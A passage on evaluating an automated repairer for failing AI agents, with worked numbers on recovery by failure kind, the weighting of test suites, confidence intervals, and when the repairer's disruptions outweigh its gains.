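Suppose a repairer recovers 98% of exact repeats of old failures, 70% of new cases with a known mechanism, and 25% of failures with a novel mechanism. A Good-Turing estimate from the developer's log puts the share of future failures with novel mechanisms at 15%. About one in five past failures with known mechanisms was an exact repeat, so the other 85% splits into 17% exact repeats and 68% new cases with a known mechanism.

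| Kind of failure | Recovered in testing | Expected share of future failures | Contribution to overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 98% | 17% | 16.7 points |
| New case, known mechanism | 70% | 68% | 47.6 points |
| Novel mechanism | 25% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| All failures | | 100% | About 68% |

The overall figure depends as much on each suite's share of the test cases as on the repairer. With the same three recovery rates, it can be almost anywhere between 25% and 98%.

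| Where the shares come from | Repeats | Known mechanism | Novel | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log above | 17% | 68% | 15% | 68% |
| An old product that does the same few jobs | 60% | 35% | 5% | 85% |
| A product just after a major redesign | 5% | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| The test sets themselves, with 200, 50 and 20 cases | 74% | 19% | 7% | 87% |

The last row shows the pooled score, which is total successes divided by total cases. Old failures dominate the total because they are the easiest to collect, and adding more of them would raise the score further without any change to the repairer. A report should therefore give the three rates separately, with the number of mechanisms each one covers, so that readers can weight them by the share of each kind of failure they expect.

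The overall figure depends more on the score for known mechanisms than on the score for novel ones. If the 25% comes from 5 successes on 20 novel mechanisms, its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Because novel failures are only 15% of the total, the overall figure would still stay between about 66% and 72%. If the 70% comes from 35 successes on 50 known mechanisms, with one new case of each, its interval is 55% to 82%, which would put the overall figure anywhere from 58% to 76%. Shifting 7 points of the total between known mechanisms and novel failures changes the overall figure by about 3 points. A developer who only wants a better estimate of overall recovery should therefore add more known mechanisms first. Someone worried about rare disasters would add novel ones, since the average gives a catastrophic failure no more weight than a trivial one.

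The 68% doesn't count jobs that the repairer breaks. If the unrepaired system would have failed in all of these cases, 68% is the value of *c* in the break-even formula. For an agent that fails on 5% of its jobs, the repairer would add 3.4 percentage points to the success rate. If it also disrupted 1% of the jobs that used to succeed, the agent would lose 0.95 points, for a net gain of about 2.5. To rule out a disruption rate above 1%, the evaluator would need to test the repairer on about 300 independent held-out jobs that used to succeed and find that none of them now fail.

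If the agent improves and fails on only 0.5% of its jobs, the same repairer with the same scores would recover 0.34 points and lose about 1, so the developer would do better to switch the repairer off.
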